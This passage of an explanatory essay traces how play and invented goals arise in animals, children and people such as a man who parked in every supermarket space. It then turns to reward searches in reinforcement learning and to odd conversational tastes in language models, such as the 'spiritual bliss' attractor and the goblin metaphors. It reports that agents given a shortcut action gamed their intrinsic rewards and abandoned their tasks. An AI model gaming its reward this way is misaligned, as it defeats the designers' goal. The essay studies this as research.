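The cubs' physical condition, rather than play, may have been the reason. Suppose that 80% of cubs in good condition survive and 40% of those in poor condition do, however much they play, and that 40 of 50 cubs in good condition play a lot, compared with 10 of 50 in poor condition. Then 36 of the 50 playful cubs survive (72%), compared with 24 of the 50 less playful ones (48%), even though play has no effect on survival in this example. The meerkat feeding experiment makes this explanation more likely, because it showed that better nutrition makes animals play more.

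Sharpe acknowledged the same problem on her blog, Mainly Mongoose (2011). She wrote that if her playful meerkats had turned out to be better fighters, she could have concluded only that meerkats *may* use play to learn to fight. Hurst-Hopf, Monroy Montemayor and colleagues also watched how much young squirrels played and then tested their temperament (*Juvenile social play predicts docility in Belding's ground squirrels*, 2023). Their result does not show whether play made the squirrels docile or docile squirrels played more.

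Experiments on rats come closer to showing what play causes. Rats that grow up without rough-and-tumble play tend to escalate encounters with strangers. According to Pellis, they are also worse at fighting, mating and coping with unfamiliar surroundings, and their prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in decisions and social behaviour, is less developed. But researchers usually prevent play by keeping a young rat alone, which also deprives it of company and touch.

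One experiment that St John Wallis and colleagues review partly addressed this. Rats raised alone were slow to change their strategy when a choice stopped bringing a reward. An hour of social play a day partly restored their flexibility, but not the inhibitory signals in the prefrontal cortex that isolation had reduced. Either isolation affects these signals in some other way, or the rats needed more play. The rats could also sniff and touch each other during that hour, so the experiment does not completely separate the effects of play from those of company.

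In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, Liu, Ilčíková and colleagues (2023) used a more precise method. They gave 53 young male rats an hour with a playmate each weekday. Some pairs met under a ceiling only 3 to 4.5 centimetres high, where they could touch but not rear up or pin each other. Other rats had a partner from a less playful strain. The researchers then tickled every rat for two minutes a day, imitating a play fight, and counted the ultrasonic calls that rats make in pleasant situations. Neither restriction reduced the number of calls.

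Deprived rats may therefore be bad with strangers for some reason other than a failure to enjoy rough contact, although the rats in this experiment had limited play rather than none. Researchers could use the same low ceilings and unplayful partners to test how rats later behave towards strangers. That would show more clearly whether deprived rats do badly with them because they missed the movements of a play fight or the give-and-take with a partner.

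Current evidence suggests that play develops general social skill and flexibility more than it perfects any particular technique. This supports the "training for the unexpected" hypothesis more than Groos's original idea. But most of the experimental evidence comes from rats, which play a great deal, and turtles may not get the same benefit.

### How useless play could spread

According to Kunz and colleagues, biologists commonly expect play to be adaptive because it is widespread despite its drawbacks. *To play or not to play?* (Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt, 2015) challenges this argument with a computer model. Each simulated animal reproduces once, asexually, and then dies. It forages when its energy falls below a threshold and otherwise rests. Its success at foraging depends on its skill and on how much food remains. The food runs down during each generation and is replenished for the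 next.

The researchers then introduced a mutant that sometimes played alone. Play used energy, carried a higher risk of death than resting and had no direct benefit. The tendency to play nevertheless spread to the whole population, although the animals continued to spend little time playing.

Play can spread even though it harms the players, because it harms other animals more. Players burn energy, so they have to eat more, which leaves less food for the others. Suppose that each of 100 animals would leave 2 offspring if none played, but that when 10 of them play, the players leave 1.8 each and the others 1.6. The next generation then contains 18 players and 144 others, so the players' share rises from 10% to about 11% even though all the animals are worse off. Biologists call such behaviour *spite*, whether or not the animal intends any harm. The effect should be strongest when few animals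 share the food, since one player's extra appetite makes little difference to a large population.

Auerbach and colleagues also tried a version in which play improved foraging. Play evolved quickly and took up more time in this version, but the players' population eventually collapsed and play disappeared, presumably because such effective foragers exhausted their food. The researchers suggest that useless play could become useful when resources expand. Their model shows that a habit with drawbacks can spread without helping the animals that have it. It is less clear how often this happens in nature, where most animals that play reproduce sexually and many breed more than once.

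### When practice pays

Mallpress and Špinka asked when a young animal should play instead of learning a skill by using it, assuming that play improves the skill. Their model follows a mammal from the age at which it can move about on its own until sexual maturity, 200 steps later. A parent provides food for the first 50 steps. At each step, the animal spends its spare time foraging, playing or resting. It needs at least 150 units of energy at maturity to breed.

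The model finds the best choice by working backwards from the last step. In outline, the calculation is

U(x, a, t) = the highest value, across the three activities, of (1 − m) × E[U(x′, a′, t + 1)]

Here U is the animal's chance of eventually breeding if it always chooses well, x is its energy, a is its ability and t is the time. The chance that a predator kills it during the activity is m, and x′ and a′ are its energy and ability at the next step. E is the average over possible outcomes. In the basic version, U at the last step is 1 if the animal has enough energy and 0 otherwise.

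In their model, Mallpress and Špinka deliberately made play a worse way to learn than foraging, with safety as its main advantage. Foraging uses 2 units of energy and has a 70% chance of bringing in 5, an average net gain of 1.5. Play uses 3 and brings in nothing. Foraging has an 80% chance of raising ability by a point, compared with 50% for play.

One version of the model suits grazing animals such as gazelles, which learn to escape predators. A novice has a 0.5% chance of dying at each step of foraging, 25 times the risk during play. An animal that foraged through the first 50 steps would have about an 18% chance of dying, even though its risk would fall as it learned. If it played instead, the risk would be about 1%, and it would gain about 25 points of ability, which would make later foraging safer. The best policy is to play in all its spare time while the parent provides food, and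 then mostly forage. Play nearly disappears if foraging is less than about six times as dangerous for a novice as playing.

The results depend on which skill play improves. If play improves hunting, as it might in a wildcat, animals should play only while a parent feeds them, and only if they start out as very poor hunters. If play improves the chance of mating, and animals learn nothing relevant from foraging, as may be true of rats, play continues until maturity. For wolves and dolphins, which hunt together, foraging may teach social skills even better than play does. Play is still worthwhile in this case because it is safer than foraging, but it starts later, after the animal has built up some reserves.

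The model shows that inefficient practice can be worthwhile, but it assumes that play is practice. For cats, this means assuming that play improves hunting, an effect Caro looked for and did not find. Mallpress and Špinka acknowledge that nothing in the model distinguishes play from a dull drill, in which an animal repeats one useful movement, as athletes do, and might learn it faster. They suggest that play is more varied because real prey and rivals are unpredictable, and because varied movements can train several abilities at once.

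### What a playing animal wants

The origin of play probably differs between species and between kinds of play. Selection may well maintain wrestling in rats because wrestling helps them develop. The evidence for such a benefit is weaker in captive otters that juggle stones, since Knowable Magazine reports that the keenest jugglers were no better than others at getting food out of puzzles. Macaques in Bali and Japan also play with stones, apparently without learning to use them as tools. The primatologist Jean-Baptiste Leca suggests that such play may be a by-product of a useful urge to explore.

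Most play is a short *distance* from what selection rewarded. Someone who knew that cats hunt and gazelles flee could have guessed what their young would enjoy, whether that enjoyment evolved for practice or was a by-product of instincts that were not otherwise in use. It would have been harder to predict that the turtle would play with a basketball.

As with the taste for sugar, what an animal likes about play is a separate question from how the liking arose. A kitten does not chase string in order to become a better hunter next year. Rats come to prefer places where they have played, which suggests that they find play rewarding, although they may partly be drawn by the company. Burghardt's definition does not settle whether animals find play rewarding, because an animal can meet its second criterion just by playing voluntarily.

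Better evidence comes from play that continues after its possible benefits have run out, which is the closest we can come to applying the replacement test to an animal. If Pellis is right that a young rodent's brain needs only a small amount of play, the rest of its wrestling does little for its development, yet it keeps wrestling. A border collie that has fetched a ball ten thousand times has very little left to learn from fetching, but it still wants someone to throw the ball again.

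## Games and the goals people make up

Kittens and gazelles mostly play at things their species also does in earnest. People do this too, but they also invent aims that no animal has ever needed. Gareth Wild, who lived in south-east London, spent six years trying to park in every space at his local supermarket (Sullivan, 2021, *Shopper spends six years parking in all 211 bays at Sainsbury's*). He excluded the spaces for motorcycles and disabled drivers, which left 211, and recorded each one on a spreadsheet after his weekly shop. When he parked in the last of them, in April 2021, he felt a "moment of elation".

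Wild's case is useful because selection cannot have favoured a wish to fill parking spaces. He doesn't seem to have picked up the goal from anyone else either, although he compared it to collecting Panini stickers, so the general idea of completing a set was familiar. Either people can come to want almost anything they decide to pursue, or some older desire leads them to pursue such goals.

### Needless costs

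Children at play make easy things harder, for example by going down a slide backwards. Chu and Schulz (2023) studied this habit in *Not Playing by the Rules*. It fits poorly with the view, common among developmental psychologists, that play is a way of finding things out.

In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds each fetched two things. One room had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. In the other, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path on the carpet. The experimenter said she needed one of the objects and asked the child to help, and she suggested that the child play a game of getting the other. The task presented as a game varied from child to child.

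Of the 38 children, 31 took the easy way when they were helping, but 25 took a harder way when they were playing. The difference was largest with the stickers, where none of the 19 helpers made a detour but 12 of the 19 players did. With the pencils, 13 of 19 players and 7 of 19 helpers chose the wall, a difference that could be due to chance.

The children who were playing pursued an arbitrary aim efficiently once they had adopted it, which Chu and Schulz call "conditionally rational" behaviour. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who didn't run straight to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back so as to do another lap.

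Children may be more businesslike when they work for somebody else, so a second set of experiments gave them purposes of their own, such as finding a ball to roll down a toy ramp. The ball might be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. In a similar task, the children looked for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Each child did one of these tasks for a purpose and then the other as a game. Chu and Schulz ran this twice, with 40 four- and five-year-olds each time. When the children needed the object, 9 of the 40 began with the larger set in the first run and 10 in the second. When the experimenter offered a game of hide-and-seek, 24 chose the larger set in the first run and 30 in the second, although most of the children could say that the smaller set was easier.

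Three-year-olds did not show this difference. Of the 29 children, 17 chose the larger set when they needed the object and 22 chose it when they were playing. Most could not say which set was easier. They may have liked the larger set in both cases without realizing that it would take longer to search.

The experimenters had told the children to play, so the results may partly reflect what children think "play" means. Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues (*Explore, Exploit, Create*, 2021) used a free-play task instead. They found that both adults and children invented many different goals and made some effort to reach them without any outside reward.

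### Gathering information or practising thought

Good evidence suggests that children play to find things out. Eleven-month-olds who see a toy apparently pass through a solid wall tend to bang it, and those who see one apparently float tend to drop it. If an adult then reveals that the wall had a hole in it, infants lose this interest. Chu and Schulz accept this but think it leaves out a large part of play.

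The drawers allow a rough calculation. If a child thinks there is a probability *p* of finding the ball in a drawer, the information she can expect from opening it, in bits, is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The ball is equally likely to be on either side of the room, so *p*, the probability that it is in a given drawer, is 1/2 for the single drawer and 1/24 for each of the twelve. Opening the single drawer gives 1 bit of information on average, and opening one of the twelve gives about 0.25. Someone looking for the ball should start with the single drawer, as most children did when they needed the ball.

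In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the experimenter asked the children which set of drawers they wanted to play with. A child could reasonably assume that the ball would be in whichever set she picked. She would then have nothing to find out if she picked the single drawer, but log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information to gain if she picked the twelve. A child who enjoyed discovering things would choose the twelve, so this experiment is weaker evidence against the information view than it first seems.

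The spiral is better evidence because the children already knew where the stickers were and learned nothing more about the box by walking in circles. They might have learned something about their own balance, but they would have learned little more by the fifth lap.

*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) offers a different explanation of why people pursue goals that seem to have little use, even for gathering information. A person could think about or do endlessly many things next, and most lead nowhere. A goal narrows the options because it indicates what would count as success, so the person can judge each idea or plan against it. This works even if the goal is foolish or out of reach. The resulting ideas can go beyond what the person already knew, and other people can use them without caring about the original goal. A culture can therefore build on plans that somebody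 first made for fun.

Wild's project shows how a pointless goal can organise behaviour. Suppose he had parked in a random space each week and waited for the set to fill up. The expected number of visits for *n* spaces is

*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

For 211 spaces this is about 1,250 visits, or 24 years of weekly shopping. He finished in six years because he kept records and looked for the spaces he still lacked. At a second car park, in Wiltshire, he applied what he had learned by taking the most popular spaces first, whenever they were free.

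It is less clear that such planning helps with anything else. Chu and Schulz call their ideas about the wider role of play speculative. They suggest that people who explore only where they expect to learn something will miss what they did not know to look for, and that arbitrary goals lead people to explore elsewhere. A supporter of the information view could accept this and say that inventing problems is just a slower way of gathering information. The two sides would still disagree about whether people must expect to learn something from each game, or whether it is enough that the habit of inventing problems is useful on average.

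One could test whether play exercises thinking by giving three groups of children the same unfamiliar objects. The first group would invent games with them, the second would explore them freely, and the third would watch a demonstration of how they work. All three groups would then try to solve a new problem. If the first group found more solutions than the others while knowing no more about the objects, that would support the idea.

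### A game as a small program

Whatever invented goals are for, people must be able to represent them in a form that lets them judge how well they are doing. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose in *Goals as reward-producing programs* that such a goal works like a short computer program that takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, then translated the 98 games they collected into a simple programming language.

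A follow-up, Davidson, Todd and colleagues, in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, used a simpler world in which players launch a ball across a screen. One participant's game was to land the ball in a grey basket, with bonus points for breaking boxes on the way. Its program amounts to

score = 10 × (1 if the ball is in the basket at the end, otherwise 0) + 2 × (number of boxes broken)

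The first part depends on where the ball is once everything has stopped moving, so a ball that drops into the basket and bounces out earns nothing for this part. The second depends on whether a box broke at any point during the shot. A shot that breaks two boxes and stays in the basket scores 14, while one that breaks three boxes and misses scores 6. Anyone who knows the program can judge any shot, compare two shots, or invent a variant by changing one part. Wild's project would make an even shorter program, with one point for each space he has parked in at least once.

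Davidson and colleagues tested whether a computer could invent such games. They first taught it what human games are like by training it to score the 98 real games higher than copies with randomly altered parts, based on 89 features of each program. The computer then made new games by repeatedly changing existing ones, and kept each new game that was the first of its type or scored higher than the previous best of that type.

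One hundred people then rated a selection of games without knowing where they came from. Machine-made games of the same types as human ones got about the same ratings as the human games on all seven questions, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. On a five-point scale, machine-made games of types that no participant had invented scored about a point lower than human games for being understandable and fun to play, and 1.4 points lower for seeming human. In one of them, players had to throw golf balls into a bin but lost four points for each ball that landed there.

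The raters often disagreed, and the estimates are imprecise enough that human games could be half a point more human-like than the matching machine-made ones. Still, the experiment shows that a fairly simple description captures much of what makes a game seem sensible to people.

When Davidson and colleagues broke the games people invented into their component structures, half of the 126 structures occurred only once, but the five most common made up almost half of all occurrences. People proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. So people mostly choose goals that bodies like ours can achieve with the objects around them, rather than choosing at random from everything a program could express.

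A program of this kind specifies what counts as success but does not explain why anybody would care about the score, since a computer generated the golf-ball game without wanting to play it.

### Taking up a goal and dropping it

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wanted only to get the ball into the hole would carry it over and drop it in. The rules forbid efficient methods like this, and players accept the rules because without them there would be no game. Wild had a similar rule, counting only the spaces he used while shopping. Without it, he could have driven round the empty car park one night and finished in about three and a half hours, at a minute per space.

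The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen built on this in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He separates *achievement play*, in which people play because they value winning, from *striving play*, in which they take on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. Twister, in which players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody topples over, shows that striving play exists. Falling over is the fun part, but only for someone who is really trying to stay up. A striving player therefore has to want to win during the game, even though winning is not why she plays. Nguyen calls such ends disposable because she can drop them afterwards without regret.

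*The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, cites the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who also observed that people may take up a sport for exercise or company, but the urge to win takes over once the match begins. Holton and colleagues think this is useful, because a footballer can work out where to kick the ball from the goal "put it in the net" but not from "be healthy".

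An experiment suggests that merely choosing a goal can make it matter to people. In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) showed adults pairs of characters in equal trouble, such as one family of kittens that was hungry and another that was lost, and asked which they wanted to help. Participants then learned what helping involved, and the characters they had chosen always needed more work, for instance 20 mouse clicks instead of 5. They could switch without losing anything, because they had not started the work. On average they still did the harder task in 2.9 of 4 stories, whereas adults who saw the work before choosing picked it in only 1.1. Children aged four to six, who had to copy drawings instead of clicking, also tended to stay with their first choice.

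In a second experiment, 41 adults each went through four such stories. In two, they learned after choosing that the characters they had picked no longer needed help. They stuck with the harder task 43% of the time in those stories, compared with 71% in the other two. Chu and Schulz think people value a goal as soon as they adopt it because it guides what they do next, and that they give it up once it becomes pointless. The participants may also have wanted to seem consistent, or felt some loyalty to the kittens they had picked, so the experiment does not isolate the value of having a goal. But the results fit Nguyen's view that people can quickly come to care about an aim and then stop caring.

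People do not always find it easy to stop pursuing a game's goals. Holton and colleagues mention runners who finish races despite bad injuries and players who lose hours trying to reach one more level. Nguyen himself worries that people carry the simple scores of games into the rest of life and start to live by them.

### Status, mastery and curiosity

These findings suggest that selection may have favoured a general ability to adopt a goal and be moved by it, without fixing what the goal would be. This would give invented goals a different kind of origin from the liking for sugar, which selection favoured directly. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue from a review of experiments that setting a goal changes what a person experiences as a reward, which such an ability would require.

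The ability could have been useful to somebody making a spear, who has to care for an afternoon about whether a stick is straight, and next week about something else. Holton and colleagues add that sticking to a chosen goal saves the effort of constantly reconsidering it and protects long-term plans from passing temptations. But both points concern useful goals. Wild's spreadsheet could be a by-product of an ability that evolved for practical tasks such as making spears, unless setting useless goals made people better at reaching useful ones. Chu and colleagues would expect that it did, but the experiments with pencils and kittens did not test this.

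A sceptic will reply that the goals are not really open, because the same few desires motivate every game. People want others to admire them, they enjoy getting better at things, and they are curious. On this view, Wild's parking spaces are only the latest way to satisfy those desires, much as ice cream satisfies a taste for fat and sugar.

Wild's account gives the sceptic some support. Williams reports in *Dad completes challenge to park in every space at local parking lot* that Wild finished his second car park, which had 108 usable spaces, in March 2026. Wild said boredom was probably the starting point, and the friendly reaction to his first project encouraged him to begin again. Status explains the first project less well, because the tweet that made it famous came only after six years of parking. Curiosity and mastery do little to explain the second project, since Wild told Williams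 that "once you have parked in one car park you have parked in them all."

The sceptic could add boredom to the list of motives, or count keeping a neat record as a kind of mastery. But if every difficult activity counts as mastery and every unfamiliar one as curiosity, no game could be an exception, and the claim explains nothing. A version worth testing would predict who gives up and when. For instance, if status were the main motive, most people should abandon a private challenge once they knew nobody would ever hear of it.

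Even if the sceptic is right about why people play, that does not settle what they want while playing. The result of the replacement test changes over time. Before he started, Wild might well have accepted another project that promised as much amusement. With 210 spaces filled, he would probably have refused the same offer and waited for the last one. Once it was over, he was ready to move on. He told Williams that he was a little sad to finish the second car park because he now had to find the next thing to do, and he had his eye on a supermarket with more than 400 spaces. This is what one would expect of striving play. On *content*, then, he wanted a full set of parking spaces for its own sake, but only for a time, and he took up that goal because he wanted something to strive for.

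The wish to have something to strive for may be a proxy. Among our ancestors, it could have gone together with learning, useful work or a good reputation, and someone who knew what selection rewarded might have predicted it. Filling the parking spaces is not a proxy in this sense, because it never went together with anything selection rewarded. It is also further from what selection rewarded than listening to a recorded lullaby or a distorted guitar, both of which still act on an evolved response to voices. Chu and Schulz point out that when other animals handicap themselves in play, they stay close to their species' normal movements. Human goals vary more widely, though *The Cultural Evolution of Human Goals* argues that people's surroundings shape which goals they think of and choose.

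A goal that people adopt this freely usually stays subordinate to the other things they care about. When an aunt offered to come along so that Wild could use her disabled badge and park in the disabled spaces too, he declined, because he did not want his "stupid parking challenge" to keep disabled people from parking. But such a goal may not stay subordinate. Holton and colleagues mention Saint Simeon Stylites, who adopted the goal of spiritual purity and lived on top of a pillar for 36 years.

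## Unplanned goals in artificial agents

Nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether it would produce the same likings again, but researchers can do something similar with artificial agents because they choose the selection pressure and can look up exactly what the resulting agent values.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called a *reward* after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. An engineer normally writes the rule that produces the reward, called the *reward function*. For a chess program, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature does not define a reward function for animals, so evolution must have given them preferences of some kind. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under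 Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a formal account of goals therefore needs a formal account of the evolution that produces them.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to study this. They separated the reward, which the agent learns from, from fitness, a score that only the researchers see. In their definition, the best reward function is

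r* = the r in R with the highest E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of reward functions under consideration, and h is everything that happens while a learner uses the reward r in one environment. F(h) is the resulting fitness, and E is the average over the environments in which the learner might live. To find r*, researchers can give each candidate reward to new learners in many environments and keep the one whose learners are fittest on average, whether or not that reward resembles fitness.

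In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two boxes stand in corners that vary between environments. A closed box contains food. When the animal opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the animal eats it immediately. The box then stays open, with a 10% chance of closing at each step. Only eating increases the animal's fitness, by 1 per meal.

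Singh and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which the animal lives for 20,000 steps but finds no food during the first 10,000. They tried 54,000 reward functions, each giving a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. The best one gave −0.05 for most hungry steps, but −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half-open. Just after a meal, it gave 0.3 if one box was open and 0.5 if both were.

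During the first half of its life, this animal is always hungry. Its reward rises above −0.05 only when it opens a box, and then by only 0.04 for a single step. That is enough for it to learn to open boxes while they are empty, so it can eat as soon as food appears. An animal rewarded only for eating would receive the same reward at each of the first 10,000 steps, whatever it did, and would have to learn afterwards that opening boxes leads to food.

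A liking for boxes helps an animal that has to learn by trial and error within a limited lifetime. A learner that already knew the rules and could work out the best plan would not need it, because a reward for eating would be enough to make it open boxes at the right time. Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed this point in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, arguing that a designer can get better results from a limited agent by giving it rewards that differ from the designer's own goal.

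The strength of such a liking also matters. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The best results came when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than for being hungry alone. Rewards that ignored thirst did less well. Some that made drinking much more attractive kept the animal from getting thirsty but left it too little time to eat.

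The liking for opening boxes is a spurious goal, because the search counted only meals. The animal has no omitted goal, since it also values eating. On *origin*, the search favoured the liking itself. On *content*, the liking would probably pass the replacement test, because an animal with free food would still get more reward with both boxes open than with one. The *distance* is short, since anyone who knew that the food was in boxes could have predicted an interest in them. Singh and colleagues also limited the possible surprises by letting the candidate rewards depend only on hunger and boxes, so the search could not have produced a taste for walking in circles.

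### Later searches for rewards

More recent research has let the reward develop gradually. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), an outer learning process adjusts the reward over many lifetimes, while an agent learns from the current version within each lifetime. The resulting rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and when the environment's rules changed, according to Metoyer's 2026 review, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*.

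Metoyer then tested whether such likings would help with an unfamiliar task and whether a shortcut could corrupt them. The agents lived in simple simulated rooms with keys, doors and boxes. Besides a reward for completing the task, each had four needs: to see something new, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close something. The needs combined into a drive,

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

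where each h is the current strength of a need, from 0 to 1, and each w is its weight. The agent received a reward equal to any fall in V. For example, satisfying a need with a weight of 1 completely, from its starting strength of 0.5, would bring a reward of 0.25.

Two search methods each tried 120 sets of needs on two tasks. The set that Metoyer chose for the main tests rewarded the first time in each episode that the agent picked something up, dropped something or operated a door or box. It also included a need for new views, which was the only need that grew back after being met. On a third task that was not used in the search, agents with these needs learned better than agents that had only the task reward or a simple bonus for novelty. But only 4 of the 20 agents with these needs learned to solve the task reliably, while all 20 agents with a hand-designed reward specific to keys and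 locked doors did.

The shortcut was a new action that instantly reduced every need to zero. Using it at the start of an episode brought a reward of 0.64, the maximum total reward available from the needs. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%, lower than with no needs at all. Picking things up and opening doors had been good proxies for progress while there was no easier way to satisfy the needs, and nothing in the search favored needs that would still work after such an action was added.

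*Habitats* (2026) describes a search that evolves a population of reward functions instead of using a single fixed measure of success. The search trains an agent on each reward function and scores every agent on every reward. A pair survives only if its agent is the best in the population at its own reward and beats random behaviour. No one plans the specific goals in advance, but the system is designed to produce new ones.

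### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The simulated animal estimated how much reward each action would lead to and usually chose the action with the highest estimate, so it is fair to say that it pursued what its reward function rewarded. Large language models, by contrast, first learn to predict human text, and developers then fine-tune them with examples and rewards to act as assistants. Fine-tuning makes rewarded kinds of reply more likely, but the model does not have to want the reward, or anything else. An odd taste in a language model could therefore be a goal, a habit or a pattern copied from human writing. A goal should lead the model to find different ways of reaching the same thing and to give up something for it, while a habit needs only a familiar cue.

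The best-known case appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with profuse thanks, Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages. Across 200 conversations, they used "consciousness" an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

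Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and had not intentionally trained the model to reach it. Claude also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of test interactions where it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that Claude has a slight bias towards such subjects, which grows as each copy builds on what the other has written. If each turn strengthened the bias by just 5%, it would be more than eleven times as strong after 50 turns. In *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish of Anthropic discuss this explanation. Bowman thinks it is about right, and that fine-tuning somehow taught the model to take conversations in a warmer, more curious and open-hearted direction. Fish is surprised that this tendency dominates so consistently, and says the causes are very uncertain.

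Their interviewer objected that a theme that reinforces itself should keep intensifying, whereas these conversations eventually calm down. Amplification could explain why they become extreme, but not why the excitement gives way to silence.

When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual stage. This counts against the idea that they wanted to reach it, though they may not have known where the conversation was heading. In another test, Opus 4 repeatedly chose between two tasks. It avoided harmful tasks and preferred ones that gave it a free choice, but showed no consistent preference for any topic. When researchers showed Claude the transcripts, it described the conversations as joyous and worth continuing, but a model trained to be warm and enthusiastic might say that about many conversations.

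### Where other models end up

Anthropic later repeated the experiment with newer models and reported the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It found the blissful ending in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, but in none between models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

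In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found that the state also occurs in models from companies other than Anthropic. They ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Four models, from four companies, settled into spiritual or symbolic language within the first half, while the other three mostly did not. One of the four was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which contradicts Anthropic's finding that the state had disappeared by that generation. The two teams used different prompts and may have counted different things. Anthropic looked for celebratory emoji, infinity symbols and affirmations in capital letters, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model judge which of six phases a conversation had reached.

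Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than from a particular model. That cannot be the whole explanation, since three of their seven models seldom reached it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* found that when copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics, they tended towards an end state that depended on the model and not on the topic. Dialogue probably amplifies a tendency that the model already has from its training.

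Other models drift towards different subjects. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, copies of GPT-5.2 repeatedly began designing procedures and frameworks. When the experimenter forbade frameworks, code and structured documents and told them to talk like a person, they still produced a branching decision system by turn 22. The post also compares versions of OLMo, an openly available model, from different stages of its training. Early versions repeated an assistant's stock phrases. In a version from late in reinforcement learning, four of five conversations ended in short meditative messages. This small sample suggests that fine-tuning can create such endings.

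GPT-5.2's persistence looks more like the pursuit of a goal than Claude's drift does, but people can also keep up a habit after deciding to stop. A reader commenting on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* compared this kind of drift to finishing a bowl of potato chips when, on reflection, you are already full. Each chip is tempting, although you never wanted to eat the whole bowl.

Fish suggests asking how well a model's apparent character predicts what it does elsewhere. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found some evidence on this. Models refused or safely answered more of the harmful requests after talking to a copy of themselves, and the improvement was larger after conversations that reached the blissful state. But the blissful conversations came mostly from different models than the other conversations, and a conversation about arithmetic also made one of the models safer. There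 is still little evidence that an interest in spirituality guides these models' general behavior.

In *origin*, the spiritual drift is therefore probably a by-product of training for warmth and curiosity, expressed in words the model learned from human writing about religion and meditation. Copying alone does not explain why models trained on so much of the same writing drift in different ways. In *content*, the drift is more likely a habit than a goal, since Claude left early when it could. The *distance* is large, because a developer who wanted a friendly assistant would hardly have expected pages of spiral emoji.

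### Goblins

OpenAI found a more definite cause for another strange taste, the tendency of ChatGPT's models to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was strongest when users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as all the other settings together.

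OpenAI then looked at a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. As mentions of the creatures became more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit also reinforced itself, because developers used some of the model's own answers as examples in later training.

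In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples containing the creatures. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding tool.

Training directly rewarded goblins in the Nerdy setting, where they were a proxy for playfulness, and they appeared elsewhere as a by-product. OpenAI also had evidence against simple copying of human text, since a general fashion on the internet should have affected all the personalities more evenly. Nothing in its account suggests that the models steered conversations towards goblins or chose tasks to mention them. They used goblins when they wrote metaphors, which looks like a habit. Someone who knew that OpenAI was rewarding a nerdy style might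 have predicted trolls and ogres, but probably not the raccoons and pigeons that also appeared.

### Philosophers and serial stories

The system card for Mythos Preview describes other tastes more informally. The model brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy, and when people asked about him it gave replies like "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." It also kept returning to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote the essay "What is it like to be a bat?" Anthropic does not say how often this happened or why.

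The model's references to Nagel could plausibly be copied from human writing, because his essay is a standard reference in discussions of consciousness. Its references to Fisher are harder to explain this way, but a human enthusiast might well write the sentence about hoping for a question, so that sentence is weak evidence that the model hoped for anything. Researchers could test this by letting the model choose what to read or discuss, first freely and then when its choice would make it do worse on a task. If it accepted worse results to read or discuss Fisher in several unfamiliar settings, that would be better evidence of a goal.

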